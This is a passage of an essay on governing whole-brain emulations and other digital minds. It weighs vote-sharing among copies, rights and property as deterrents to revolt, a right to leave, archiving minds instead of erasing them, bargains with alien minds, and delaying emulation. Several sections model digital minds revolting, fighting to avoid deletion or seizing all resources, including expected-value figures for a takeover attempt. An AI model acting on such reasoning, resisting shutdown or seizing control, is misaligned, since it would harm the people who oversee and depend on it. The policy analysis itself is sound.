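The second row follows the rule in *3. Uploading*, where Dearnaley proposes that an emulation should inherit the vote and the human rights of the person it came from. All copies of that person share that one vote and one set of rights. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule, under which someone who duplicates herself shares her voting power with the duplicates. Copying then creates no new votes, so nobody has a reason to make copies for political gain.

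The rule would work less well over time, because people who are copied at death would never leave the electorate. In a stable population where adults vote for sixty years and everyone is scanned at death, copies of the dead would hold half of all votes after sixty years. The rule also leaves unclear how to count a mind such as Emma, whom a company made from thousands of brain scans.

Sharing one set of rights is harder to defend than sharing a vote. If a million copies shared one person's moral claims, torturing one copy might count as a millionth of a crime. The engineer's copies begin to differ on their first day at work, so there is little reason to count them as one victim. Kent asks whether living the same life many times is worth more than living it once, but that question concerns exact repeats, isolated from the world and given the same inputs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs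 of a program contain twice as much experience as one. A better rule would divide one vote among the copies and give each of them full protection from harm.

### Rights, pay and a way to leave

Dearnaley argues that emulations would resent second-class status as much as anyone else. He thinks a society must therefore either prevent uploading or give emulations rights as close to human rights as it can. Rights would remove resentment as a motive for revolt, and property would give emulations a reason to keep the peace because, as Hanson says, copies with savings would depend on the same courts and banks as everyone else.

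A copy who owns property has more to lose by joining a revolt. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth $1 million to each copy, and a failed one would cost her everything she owns. A copy with no property gains by joining, however small the chance of success. If she owns the $52,000 bond, she gains only if the chance is above about 5%. She could not save that much on wages near subsistence, so whoever starts her would have to provide the money. Owning property would deter only copies who act out of self-interest. An engineer who revolts to free her friends may not care about losing her savings.

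The right to leave is more complicated for software than for people. If the engineer moves to another company's server but her old employer keeps her file, he can restart her from it, and a copy of her will still work for him. A real right to leave would require him to give up the file. He would then lose what he spent on training her, and might stop training anyone. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman would limit a digital mind's freedom to sell valuable skills and knowledge that others paid to develop. A fixed term of service could balance the worker's interest in leaving with the employer's interest in recovering the money, provided that resetting her didn't restart the term.

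They also recommend storing AI systems instead of erasing them, and think it reasonable to spend around 0.1% of a system's running cost on this. For the engineer, that would be ten cents a week. An owner who thought a copy was dangerous could suspend her, and a later, safer society could revive and compensate her. If she believed this would happen, she would have less reason to fight for her life. But whoever next controls the archive could do what they like with the stored mind.

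Copied workers would need basic protections that they cannot sign away, because consent alone would not protect them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone unusually compliant could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agree to the terms.

Lawmakers have so far been more interested in denying rights to software. A 2024 Utah law forbids the state's public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property. Both measures are about AI, but a court might well apply such wording to an emulation. Such a ruling would keep copies out of elections, but it would also prevent them from owning savings, which might make them want to protect the law.

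Full rights, by contrast, could let the copies take biological people's wealth legally, without a revolt. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a large digital majority to control welfare payments and the property system. Giving the copies protection, pay and a way to leave, but very few votes, would prevent this. But it would also leave 20 million people in the referendum example paying taxes to a parliament they could hardly influence, and disenfranchised majorities have often revolted.

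A constitution could let humans and digital minds each veto decisions that threaten their basic interests. Northern Ireland's assembly requires support from both unionists and nationalists for some decisions. This has helped to keep the peace, but the government has also stopped working for years at a time. An economy of fast copies could change drastically during a deadlock that long.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making sure that most digital minds want to preserve the rights of biological people. They compare this to how societies support expensive minorities, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. With emulations, it would mean emulating people who already think this way and checking that later copies still do. Letting earlier saved versions of a mind veto changes to it, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, could help with the checking.

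### Would the same bargain work on alien minds?

The engineer's employer knows roughly what people want, so offering her savings and a right to leave would influence her. He might have no idea what to offer an alien mind. Some alien minds could be satisfied with very little, and Shulman and Bostrom give the example of one that only wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. Others might have a use for all the matter within reach.

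Guaranteeing a mind a share of resources could make peace as attractive to it as trying to seize everything. The share needed depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to the mind. Suppose it has a 10% chance of seizing everything and gets nothing if it fails. If doubling its resources always doubles their value to it, it would need a guaranteed share of at least 10%. If the value grows with the square root of the resources, 1% would be enough. At a 50% chance of success, the required shares would be 50% and 25%.

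With money, most people are closer to the second case, since a second house matters less to them than the first. That makes human-like minds easier to buy off. But some human wants can't be satisfied for everyone. If all 100,000 copies of the engineer want to run the company, no pay rise will satisfy them all. A fanatic may also value each new convert as much as the last, so a human-like mind can be as hard to bargain with as an alien one.

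Any such bargain also requires both sides to keep their word. The engineer and an employer can each judge whether the other seems honest, but both would find an alien mind harder to judge. Courts could enforce a deal, but only while they were stronger than both sides.

### Developing emulation early and in the open

Eckersley and Sandberg advise developing emulation early, while slow computers would limit how quickly it could change the world. Feygin and colleagues agree, and describe scarce computing power as a natural barrier. If the first emulation needs most of a supercomputer, nobody can quickly start a million more, so governments have time to write laws.

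Sandberg's model shows how much the order of discoveries could matter. It generates 100,000 imaginary futures, each with its own dates for when computers, scanning and neuroscience become good enough. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready, and the median date is 2064. If computers are last, $1 million buys at most one emulation at the start. If scanning or neuroscience is last, $1 million could buy several billion in the most extreme quarter of cases. Emulation would also arrive with less warning, because a breakthrough in neuroscience could follow decades when the field seemed stuck. Sandberg stresses that the dates depend on his own guesses, but the difference between the two kinds of future doesn't depend on any particular date.

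The advice is harder to follow than it was in 2014. If running a faithful emulation would cost $40,000 an hour on today's hardware, and the price halves every two years, it will cost about $40 an hour in twenty years. Early development would therefore help only if scanning and neuroscience caught up very soon, which would take a crash programme. AI companies might learn from such a programme how parts of the brain work long before it produced an emulated person. Eth (2017) notes that Bostrom considers AI inspired by the brain more dangerous than either emulation or AI built without copying the brain, so hurrying could produce the most dangerous of the three first.

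Publishing emulation research openly is meant to prevent one company or government from having the only digital workforce. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour this, provided that people can keep their computers secure. The condition matters because nobody can withdraw a published method if security later turns out to be poor. Researchers could reduce the danger by publishing their methods and software but never the file of a scanned person. Rivals could then check the work and build their own emulations from volunteers without getting a copy of anyone already scanned.

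### Waiting

The simplest way to avoid both wronging digital minds and being overthrown by them is not to create any. Bradley and Saad want AI development to avoid both building systems that threaten people and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Waiting would avoid both dangers, but they doubt that it is realistic because somebody else may go ahead. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn the most ethical companies and countries against adopting rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and would prefer everyone to act together.

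Competition may be weaker for emulations than this suggests. If AI agents can do the engineer's job for less money, a country that bans human emulation gives up very little. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, partly because there is no great profit in it. A ban on scanning would also be easier to enforce than a limit on copying, because scanning a whole human brain takes a large laboratory and, with present methods, a dead volunteer, while copying the finished file takes only a computer. Governments would therefore have their best chance to impose a ban before the first scan, when no company's income depends on emulations and a ban would not end any emulation's life.

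Delaying emulation also has drawbacks. People who are dying now might lose their only chance to continue in some form, and the world would have no emulated researchers to help make AI safe. The lack of emulated researchers matters less if AI is likely to arrive before emulation.

A ban on brain scanning would not cover human-like minds made by training AI to imitate people. Companies already train AI agents on human writing and give them personalities that customers like, and some customers may want a companion that does not want to be switched off. For a delay to be useful, developers would also have to avoid training agents to want freedom, property or revenge. A rule against such training would be much harder to enforce than a scanning ban, because inspectors would have to examine what an agent wants instead of looking for a laboratory.
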